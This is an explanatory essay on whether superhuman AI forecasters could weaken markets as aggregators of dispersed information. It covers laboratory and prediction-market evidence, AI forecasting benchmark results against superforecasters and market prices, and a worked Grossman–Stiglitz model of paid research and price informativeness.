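# Could superhuman AI forecasters break markets as aggregators of dispersed information?

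## How a market price gathers what people know

A market price is the amount at which a buyer and a seller agree to trade. For shares, bonds, commodities and bets on future events, the price also works as a forecast, because a sensible buyer won't pay $40 for a share they expect to be worth $30. Traders have different information about what a share is worth. For example, a supplier may have seen a company's orders fall, while an analyst may have read its accounts more closely than anyone else. Their trades move the price, so people who have none of these facts can see their combined effect in a single number. Economists call this the aggregation of dispersed information.

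AI forecasters are AI systems, usually language models with search and other tools, that give probabilities or values for future events. Better forecasts would seem to improve prices, but aggregation depends on many people separately finding information, risking money on it, and making up their own minds. Some of them might stop if a few firms owned forecasters far better than any human, or if most traders relied on the same one.

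### Scattered knowledge

The classic account of the process began as an argument against central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, but argued that nobody has them. Much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty or a foreman's knowledge of an idle machine. A central office loses such facts when it compiles statistics, because it has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, a commentary on Hayek, stresses that much of this knowledge is also tacit (people act on it without being able to put it into words) and therefore doubts that AI solves the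 problem.

Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. A few people learn of it directly and bid up the price of the available tin. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know, or need to know, whether the cause was the mine or the new use.

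Galiani points out that prices in this role need only move in the right direction, not be exactly right. The price of a financial asset can be tested more strictly, because the asset eventually pays out and anyone can compare the price with the payout. This test is easiest to see in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

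### Three clues, one price

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses a market small enough to follow by hand. Its traders were AI models, but the logic is the same for people. A contract pays £1 if a company hits its profit target, and in one version the company hits it only if sales pass a million in each of three countries. Each country has an independent 50% chance of doing so. Three traders, called Ann, Ben and Cara here, each learn the result for one country, and all of them know the rules. Before anyone learns a result, the chance of three successes is one in eight, so suppose the price starts at 12.5p.

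Suppose all three results are good. Ann knows the first country's result, which leaves two tosses, so she values the contract at 25p and buys until the price gets there. Ben sees the price double and infers that Ann's news was good, because she would have sold the contract down to nothing if it had been bad. His own news is also good, which leaves one toss, so he buys until the price reaches 50p. Cara reads both moves in the same way, adds her own clue and buys until the price is close to £1. The price now reflects all three clues, although the traders never told each other what they knew.

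The price gathers the traders' clues only if they infer from it what the others know. If each trader used only his or her own clue, Ben would value the contract at 25p, see that it already traded at 25p and do nothing. Cara would do the same, and the price would stay at a quarter of what the contract is certain to pay. Worse, if Ann and Ben had bad news and Cara had good news, Cara's buying would push the price of a worthless contract back up from zero.

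The two markets differ in price informativeness, which is how much knowing the price reduces uncertainty about the asset's future payoff. The average squared gap between the best available forecast and the payoff measures that uncertainty. Over all possible combinations of clues, this average is 0.109 for a person who knows only the rules. Knowing the final price cuts it by one seventh, to 0.094, if traders ignore one another, and to zero if they learn from one another. But learning from one another takes reasoning about what others know, which people find hard. Galanis notes that in experiments most subjects manage no more than two steps of it.

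### Who trades with whom

In Galanis's design, a computer program sells contracts to anyone and raises the price with each sale. With the program's settings, Ann's clue would lead her to buy about 85 contracts for about £15 in total and make a £69 profit when they paid out. Ben would make the same profit, and Cara almost as much. The experimenter funds these profits, but in most real markets the money has to come from other traders.

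Ann, Ben and Cara are informed traders, meaning that their forecasts of the payoff are better than one based on the price alone. They have private information, which is any fact or observation that some traders have and the public record does not contain. Public information is any record that anyone may read, whether or not they can analyse it well. An AI forecaster that drew better conclusions than anyone else from published accounts would therefore be an informed trader without any private information.

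Noise traders are on the other side, buying or selling for reasons unrelated to the payoff. For example, a family might sell shares to buy a house, or a fund might sell because its investors want their money back. Their losses help pay for informed traders' research, and their orders make it harder to tell which orders come from informed traders. If every order came from someone with inside knowledge, nobody would want to take the other side.

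Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same time, so most markets also have market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell and who earn the difference between their two prices. A market maker might buy a contract at 49p and sell it at 51p, a bid-ask spread of 2p. After a large purchase, the market maker will usually raise both prices. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) explains this using the standard models, in which prices rise because the other traders cannot rule out that the buyer knows something. This is how private information enters the price without the buyer disclosing it. Price discovery is the whole movement of a price towards what the asset is worth. A market is liquid if people can trade a lot in it quickly without moving the price far.

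### How well human markets do it

In a laboratory market, experimenters can measure what share of traders' private information reaches the price, because they hand that information out. Nobody can do this outside a laboratory, where there is no way to count the private facts that traders hold. Plott and Sunder (1988) ran the founding test in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. In one of their markets, an asset would pay 50, 240 or 490 units of laboratory money. Half the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest learned the other, so the traders together had enough information to identify the payoff.

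Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how the price could reveal the asset's true value. Suppose the three possible amounts, 50, 240 and 490, are equally likely and the true one is 50. Traders who know "not 240" value the asset at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Traders who know "not 490" value it at 145. Anyone who knew "not 50" would value it at 365 and would pay 300. When nobody offers 300, an attentive trader can conclude that nobody holds the clue "not 50", so the true amount must be 50.

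Plott and Sunder found that prices came close to what the traders' combined information implied when the asset paid every holder the same, and also when each outcome had its own contract. Prices did not come close when a single asset paid different traders different amounts. In that case, the other traders could not tell whether a keen buyer knew something or simply had more to gain.

The successes have not held up well. Corgnet and colleagues repeated those experiments with four times as much data and found that prices were no closer to the pooled answer than to what traders would pay based on their own clue alone. When they combined the two helpful features, equal payoffs and a contract for each outcome, as most working prediction markets do, prices were closer to the pooled answer in all eight sessions. Eight sessions are not many, and the team asked for an independent repeat. The published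 version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2022), calls aggregation "fragile".

*How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) provides the broadest measurement, using 664 experimental markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. Laboratory markets are short, small and full of students, so the exact share may not carry over to a stock exchange. Still, the result casts doubt on Hayek's argument as a description of what markets reliably achieve, because private information is the dispersed kind that he said prices gather.

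Field evidence looks better, at least where a lot of money changes hands. Trading on prediction markets reached nearly $64 billion in 2025, according to *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026). *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that prices on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, were more accurate in the national race of the 2024 presidential election than every forecaster who relied on polls. But that is one election, and traders who favoured the winner could have been lucky. Company earnings offer more trials. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports that a day before the announcement, prices on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, compared with 62% for analysts.

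Gomez-Cram's other finding is more relevant to AI. Across 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, about 3% earned persistent profits and accounted for most of the price discovery. The majority supplied most of the trading volume, added nothing to accuracy and lost money to the rest. An accurate price therefore requires only a few good forecasters and a crowd willing to trade with them. But account records cannot show whether those few have better facts or only analyse the same facts better.

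Prices can be inaccurate in markets that attract little interest. The magazine Asterisk (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in the last days of 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, but it paid out. Kalshi's COVID markets averaged about $8,000 in trades at the time. Prices in large markets can also be biased. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices in political markets on both Kalshi and Polymarket are too close to 50%.

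Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether traders correct a wrong price. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. These trades contained no information, so efficient markets should have closed the ten-point gap between the raised and lowered prices. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Markets with an above-median number of traders reversed 33% of the price change within a week, compared with 17% in the others.

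These were tiny markets, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost them more than the equivalent of two dollars to move, so the result is weak evidence about the price of a large company's shares. Their explanation is of wider interest. Traders treat the price itself as evidence, and the more weight they give it, the longer a baseless push to the price lasts. Ben makes the same inference. He has to learn from the price for the clues to be combined, but he cannot tell a purchase by Ann from one by an economist running an experiment.

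### Why a wrong price matters

Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) describe how people other than traders, including managers, providers of capital and regulators, learn from prices and act on what they learn. Even a manager who knows the firm far better than the stock market does can learn from its share price if the price reflects something he or she did not already know, such as what outsiders think of a rival's product. A lender may charge more after a borrower's shares fall, and a government may use the bond market to estimate the next year's inflation.

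A change in a company's share price can have large consequences even when nothing about the company's value has changed. When investors pull money out of a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares whatever its managers think of the companies. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, used such withdrawals to isolate the effect of price on takeovers. A fall in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile raised the likelihood of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 6%. A price that is too low can even become partly correct, if lenders believe it and refuse credit to a sound firm, which then loses value.

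### What it would mean for a market to break

Human markets are useful but imperfect at gathering what people know, and a market full of AI forecasters should be judged against that imperfect standard. "Break" could mean four different things.

Prices may carry fewer new facts if people stop looking for private information, or stop trading on it, until the price reflects only a good analysis of what was already public. *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) reports a small version of this in a laboratory market, where releasing a public signal reduced demand for private information and made prices less informative. The problem may not be visible from outside. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) describes experimental markets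 whose prices were fairly steady even though they had no correlation with value.

Ordinary traders and market makers who expect to lose to a better forecaster can demand a wider spread or stop trading. If they stop, the forecaster has nobody to trade with, and its knowledge doesn't reach the price.

Traders' mistakes tend to cancel out when they make them separately. But when thousands of traders take the same advice, or fast programs react to one another's orders before a person can step in, the mistakes add up and prices can swing away from value, sometimes suddenly.

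*People no longer need prices.* A manager who can get a better forecast from an AI has less reason to consult the market. The Asterisk article, whose author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, suggests that most people would probably already prefer a chatbot's answer to a Polymarket price, even if the answer were less accurate. Markets would have failed only in a limited sense, because people would still get forecasts. But replacing prices would achieve little if the AI had taken its best evidence from them.

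## How good AI forecasters are, and who has them

Most published tests of AI forecasters compare them with people, and the best systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. A trader would want to know whether an AI forecaster can improve on the market price, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a research process. The company Cassi AI had the top system in the July 2026 results of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the system's method. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards outdated or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts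 from the remaining results, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

The hedge fund Bridgewater built a similar system, the AIA Forecaster, with a last step called calibration. Flahavan explains in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, and that a statistical correction can undo this. For example, if events that a system rates at 70% happen 80% of the time, the correction can change its next 70% forecast to 80%.

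In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecasts he collected can't be scored until then. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to answer 7%, and it cited 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, answered 8.8%. Alexander also asked a superforecaster, a person with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and she said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

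The main advantage of these systems may be how thoroughly they can research a question. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week. For example, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results published as Amharic PDFs. De Neufville works with Preseen, but also reports that the systems can't read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes misapply probability.

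AI forecasters can also be slow to react to news. Flahavan built one that runs on a small, cheap model. A few hours before a British police chief retired, it gave him a 27% chance of resigning. Its forecast of whether Iran's government would fall also moved less than Polymarket's odds when the headlines changed. Flahavan attributes this to the forecaster giving more weight to how often such things have happened in the past. That is often sensible, but a trader who reacts late to news trades after the price has already moved.

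### Compared with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a forecasting test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Manifold, and are more often about one-off events.

ForecastBench grades answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. It then converts the score to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary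 people 62.8. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that a forecaster could also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which is well short of certainty.

AI systems quickly caught up with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier round of results, in which superforecasters were still ahead and the best model was GPT-4.5. The pollster Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.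 A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

The human forecasts in this comparison are also old. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different, later questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although research shows that teams outperform individuals. The objection is fair, despite the company's obvious interest in the matter. The institute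 planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment replied that repeating the same design would leave the main flaw in place.

More recent human forecasts come from *FutureEval*, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Each season, hand-picked professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. Metaculus put their lead in spring 2026 at 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 points in the bots'. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the summer gap at 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935.

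People look stronger in the individual rankings. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The near-tie applies only to the top ten bots, so someone who has an AI forecaster doesn't necessarily have a good one. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions per season. In spring 2026, people came first and second and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer tournament still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. But Preseen's bot had been about 40th in July, which suggests that luck matters a lot over fifty questions. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

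### Compared with the market price

An AI forecaster could match superforecasters and still be useless to a trader if its forecasts used only information already reflected in the price. ForecastBench makes this hard to judge because its market questions include the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the prices in its prompts.

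*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price in the prompt. As of 11 August 2026, the average squared error of prices on the day forecasts were due was 0.0769. The price in the prompt is ten days older, which raises the error to about 0.0845. Under the index formula, that error gives a score of 70.93 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that.

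ForecastBench also runs its own basic models, which lack the tools of the outside entries, with and without showing them the market price. They scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by repeating the price unchanged.

Dominus then tested 527 entries on 423,396 forecasts and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that an entry beat the market, so 527 tests would produce about 13 such results by luck alone. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they had when forecasting, but the test uses the more accurate price from the due date, so some of them may have matched the earlier price.

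Two forecasters came close to passing. Cassi's system scored 5.67 index points more than copying would earn, and the median superforecast scored 4.67 points more. Tested individually, without the correction, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus considers it fair to leave out the correction because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on what must have been largely the same questions. The argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, but their result comes from just 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

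A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information the price lacks. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much adding a model's forecast to the price improves predictions of outcomes (*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, 2026). Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the gain was about 0.001 nats, a unit of information. If the price typically gives a 60% probability to what ends up happening, adding a model's forecast would raise that to about 60.06%. By the same measure, adding a superforecaster's forecast would raise the 60% to nearly 66%, although that figure comes from a single round. Newer models did no better than older ones.

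Most of the models in that study had only standard prompts. Outside entries with research tools did slightly better, but Vaticinus Research calls the difference fragile. The best evidence on the other side is Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which has such tools. According to Flahavan, it was less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

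This is possible because the AI and the market price are wrong in different ways. Suppose the price is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the AI by 12, and that their errors are unrelated. The average of the two will typically be wrong by about 8 points. But if the AI always errs in the same direction as the price, averaging raises the typical error to 11 points, and a trader would do better to ignore the AI. An AI forecaster that bases its forecast mostly on the price is close to the second case.

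The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary of the results, the AI only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut, market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast was below 90%. This is weak evidence, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.006.

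Results on ForecastBench's market questions may be weak evidence for or against AI forecasters' ability to beat stock markets. Half of the questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement. But some of the prices come from Manifold, the play-money site where random price changes lasted for weeks. If most AI forecasters can't beat those prices, the same methods are unlikely to beat a large company's share price.

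### Claims of profit

Some companies say they already beat markets with real money. One founder told Alexander his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is built so that a general rise or fall in shares has little effect on it. Alexander believes them, but these are the founders' own accounts of their products.

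Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. The chance of winning 16 double-or-nothing bets in a row on a fair coin is about 1 in 65,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain any one person's success, but if each of the 1.7 million Polymarket accounts mentioned earlier tried it, about 26 would succeed. People who lost their $35 would also be unlikely to report it at a conference. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the lucky winners included the makers of AI forecasters, so the claim deserves some weight.

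Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again, which would have made him more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. If the story is true, it shows that many small markets were mispriced and that an AI could find them. A person might need hours to find one such market, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. Astral Codex Ten notes that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. An AI could therefore make this kind of profit by being much faster than the best human forecasters, even if it were no more accurate.

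### Whether there is a ceiling

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, expect AI forecasters to improve little beyond the human level. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they say that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" because so much depends on chance, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple tools.

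The Metaculus results fit this prediction so far, but they would also fit a system that will go on to pass the human level. The bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. Their further gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784). They may be levelling off, or one season may be too short to tell. In July, Alexander expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year.

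AI forecasters also remain weak in some areas where people have not clearly reached a limit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Investors ask such questions constantly. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, though that summer forecasters of both kinds had given this only a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year.

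Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a forecaster near the ceiling could make a lot of money, because small differences in accuracy can matter far more in trading than on a benchmark. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and its contract trades at 60p. A forecaster who knows the true chance will still have an average Brier score of 0.21 on such events, because the outcome is uncertain. The market's score will be 0.22. That difference would be easy to miss on a leaderboard, and it would take more than 300 such questions to distinguish it from luck. But the forecaster can buy for 60p a contract worth 70p on average, an expected return of 17%.

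The ceiling also refers to the best human forecasters, and market prices are not always as accurate as their forecasts. Results on the 57 questions suggest that superforecasters can improve on some prices. If so, an AI that only matched them could too, and in far more markets than they have time for.

### Who could hold an edge

The best AI forecasters belong to several companies. In the July results, the systems that the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish from superforecasters came from Cassi, a forecasting specialist, and from xAI and Google DeepMind, which make their own models. In a preliminary ranking that covered only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The top three came from Torchcast, which combines models it trained with commercial ones.

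An AI laboratory can use a new model before releasing it, while a specialist that relies on other companies' models has to wait. If a much better model would make a much better forecaster, the laboratory would have an advantage until the release, and outsiders could not easily measure that advantage. But the evidence that better models add information beyond what is already in the market price is poor. Vaticinus Research found no improvement over two years of new models, at least without research tools.

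Hedge funds and large trading firms have the money to make large trades, which most forecasting start-ups lack. Bridgewater has its own AI forecaster and also tries to hire human superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten mentions that the trading firm Jane Street is building a data centre, but can only guess at its purpose. Trading firms may also have data that nobody else can buy, such as records of their own customers' orders. A rival that copied a firm's scaffold and rented the same model would still lack those records.

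A lead that comes only from having a better system may be short. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasters. In December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If both estimates held for forecasting, anyone could download a model as good as today's best specialised forecaster in about nine months. A competitor who built a good scaffold around an open model might need only three months. These figures are rough, because a model can be further behind in forecasting than on general benchmarks, and Raschka's comparison leaves out models that the laboratories haven't released.

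They also measure how long rivals take to reach a fixed level, not how long a firm can stay ahead. The leader may have a better system by the time rivals reach that level. A firm that kept improving its forecaster could hold an edge for years, even if each new version gave it only a few months' lead.

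## The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Anyone who builds a better forecaster has to recover its cost by trading, which is possible only while the price is still wrong. Ann, Ben and Cara, the three traders in the earlier example, got their clues for free. Suppose each clue had cost £10. A fourth trader who bought no clue could have watched the price rise to nearly £1 and known as much as the other three combined. If watching the price were always as good as doing research, nobody would pay for research, and the price would have none to reflect.

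Knowledge at Wharton traces this argument to a 1976 paper by the economist Sanford Grossman. He showed that a competitive price could summarise all traders' information so well that each trader learned more from the price than from their own information. Four years later, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz described "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what researchers know and the rest is just valuable enough to pay for the research.

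### The model

Traders choose between a safe asset, which here simply returns the money put into it, and a risky one that pays an uncertain amount u. The payoff has two parts:

u = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ by paying a research cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. For a share, θ might be the profit a careful analyst could predict, and ε the effect of a factory fire next month.

All traders dislike risk to the same degree, a. A trader would give up a/2 times the variance of the payoff to be rid of the risk on one unit of the asset, however rich or poor he or she is. Someone who has paid for θ and faces a price P will want to hold

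(θ − P) / (a · Var(u|θ))

units. Var(u|θ) is the variance of the payoff for a person who knows θ, which is just the variance of ε. Informed traders therefore buy more when their forecast is further above the price, and less when they are more cautious or less certain. Uninformed traders follow the same rule, but have to use the best forecast they can make from the price, with the larger variance Var(u|P). The smaller Var(u|P) is, the more informative the price.

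The number of units available per trader, x, varies at random. This plays the part of noise trading, because when noise traders sell, everyone else has more to hold. The price settles where total demand equals x. An uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether θ is high or supply is short. If λ is the share of traders who are informed, Grossman and Stiglitz show that reading the price is equivalent to seeing

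θ − (a · Var(u|θ) / λ) · (x − average x)

The second term adds noise to the signal. It shrinks when more traders are informed, and also when informed traders are more willing to take risks or have better information, because they then trade more heavily on what they know.

The last step is to let traders decide whether to pay for research. Averaged over all the values that θ and x might take, the ratio of an informed trader's expected utility to an uninformed trader's is

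e^(ac) · √(Var(u|θ) / Var(u|P))

The first factor is the burden of the cost, and the second is the benefit of a better forecast. Utility is a negative number in this model, so a ratio below 1 means that research pays. In that case more traders buy the signal, the price becomes more informative, Var(u|P) falls and the ratio rises. The process stops when the ratio reaches 1 and traders are indifferent between buying the signal and reading the price. Setting the ratio to 1 and squaring gives

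Var(u|P) = e^(2ac) · Var(u|θ)

People who only read the price thus face more uncertainty than researchers, by a factor that depends only on the cost of research and on risk aversion, not on the amount of noise trading or the number of informed traders. In money terms, the signal is worth ln(Var(u|P) / Var(u|θ)) / 2a to a trader, and traders keep buying it until that value falls to its cost, c.

### A better signal on open sale

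Suppose the payoff has a variance of 1, a is 1 and research costs 0.05. The factor is then e^0.1, or 1.105. If θ explains half of the variance, the remaining variance is 0.5 for a trader who does the research and 0.553 for one who only reads the price. If nobody had done the research, the signal would be worth 0.347 to the first buyer, about seven times its cost. Competition lowers the signal's value to 0.05, at which point the price reflects 89% of the variation in the signal.

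If AI raises the share of the variance that the signal explains from half to four fifths, at the same cost, the unexplained share falls to 0.2 for researchers and 0.221 for people who only read the price. Those people now know far more than researchers did before the AI existed, even though they have never used it.

The number of traders who pay for research can fall even as the price becomes more informative. If the supply per trader has a standard deviation of 0.2, 41% of traders buy the signal when it is weaker and 27% buy it when it is stronger. Each buyer trades more heavily on a more precise signal, so fewer buyers are enough to move the price most of the way to the value the signal implies. A shrinking research industry is therefore not by itself evidence that prices are getting worse. When the original signal is poor, however, improving it can lead more traders to buy it.

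Making the same research cheaper helps much less. If the weaker signal cost 0.01 instead of 0.05, about 98% of traders would buy it, but the unexplained variance would fall only from 0.553 to 0.510. At a slightly lower cost everyone would buy it, and further savings would not make the price any more informative. So an AI that does an analyst's work for a few dollars, but no better, would mainly lead more people to do the analysis, although in a real market it could also make research worthwhile on companies that no analyst had covered.

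Each user benefits less from a better forecaster as more traders adopt it. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, calculates that in one competitive market the private benefit of an AI upgrade falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 (in the model's units of money) as other traders upgrade too.

### A better signal that few can buy

These gains depend on anyone being able to buy the signal. Suppose instead that a fixed share of traders has the AI's signal and the others have no research at all. The formula for the blur then gives the uncertainty that remains for a person reading the price:

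| Share of traders with the AI signal | Variance left unexplained by the price |
|---|---|
| 27% (the result of open sale) | 0.221 |
| 10% | 0.333 |
| 5% | 0.556 |
| 2% | 0.867 |
| 1% | 0.962 |

With 5% of traders informed, the price is no more informative than it was when anyone could buy the weaker signal. With 1%, it is almost uninformative, even though those traders have an excellent forecast. They are too cautious to buy enough to push the price to where they think it should be, and the noise outweighs what they do buy. They also have good reason to keep the signal to themselves, because when 5% of traders have it, it is worth 0.51 to each of them, ten times what research costs in this example.

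Exclusive AI is less damaging than the table suggests for two reasons. First, the number of informed traders matters less than how much risk they will bear. If the 5% were willing to take positions four times as large, they would affect the price as much as 20% of ordinary traders, and the unexplained variance would be 0.238. A hedge fund with a lot of capital could do this. But its own trades would move the price, which would give it a reason to trade less. The model leaves out this effect because it assumes every trader is too small to move the price.

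The other is that the remaining traders need not give up research. Suppose they can still buy the weaker signal for 0.05. If the price left more than 0.553 unexplained, that signal would be worth more than its cost, and more of them would buy it. So in this model, as long as ordinary research is available at the same cost and some traders choose to go without it, an exclusive forecaster might improve the price very little but can't make it less informative than it was before. Outside the model, ordinary research could become more expensive or disappear. A bank that closes its research department because a rival's AI has taken the profits can't reopen it as soon as the price becomes less informative.

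### Nearly free research and vanishing noise

As research becomes nearly free, traders who only look at the price learn almost as much as those who do the research. But people trade largely when they disagree, and when everybody has the same signal, they make the same forecast and have little reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that markets whose prices reveal a lot of information will be thin.

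A very good signal has a similar effect. If AI could explain 99% of the variance at a cost of 0.05, the price would leave only 0.011 unexplained, and 6% of traders being informed would be enough to keep it there. As the signal approaches perfection, both the informed share and the amount of trade approach zero. With a perfect signal, there is no equilibrium. If anyone bought it, the price would reveal it fully and the buyer would have wasted the money, but if nobody bought it, anyone could make a riskless profit by doing so. A superhuman forecaster would not be perfect, since some of the future is down to chance, but better forecasters would move a market in this direction.

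Reducing noise trading without eliminating it leaves prices as informative as before. With less random buying and selling, a given number of informed traders makes prices more informative, but that makes research less profitable, so some of them stop, which exactly offsets the gain. In the example with the AI signal, cutting the noise to a tenth cuts the informed share from 27% to 2.7%. With no noise, as with a perfect signal, no share of informed traders is stable, because either everyone wants to stop doing research or everyone wants to start.

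In practice, the market would probably shut first, because running a market costs money and, as Grossman and Stiglitz point out, trade shrinks towards zero as the noise does. They add that opening new markets can also remove noise. A company's share price is hard to interpret because it depends on two unknowns, θ and the supply. If traders could also bet on whether the company would do better than expected, they could work out both unknowns from the two prices. That would require the bet's own price to be free of noise, which is hard to believe given the record of small prediction markets.

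*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) argues that, even without noise, prices fully reveal traders' information only if traders' caution does not change with their wealth. Otherwise, prices may combine clues differently from probability theory. Suppose three traders have independent clues about an event that began as an even bet, and their clues lead them to chances of 90%, 50% and 10%. Pooling the clues properly means adding up the logarithms of the odds, which gives 50%. If the clues instead lead them to 95%, 30% and 25%, proper pooling gives 73%. But if the traders are equally rich and their caution falls with wealth in one standard way, the price will be the plain average of their chances. That is 50p in both cases, so an outsider who sees the price can't tell which set of clues produced it.

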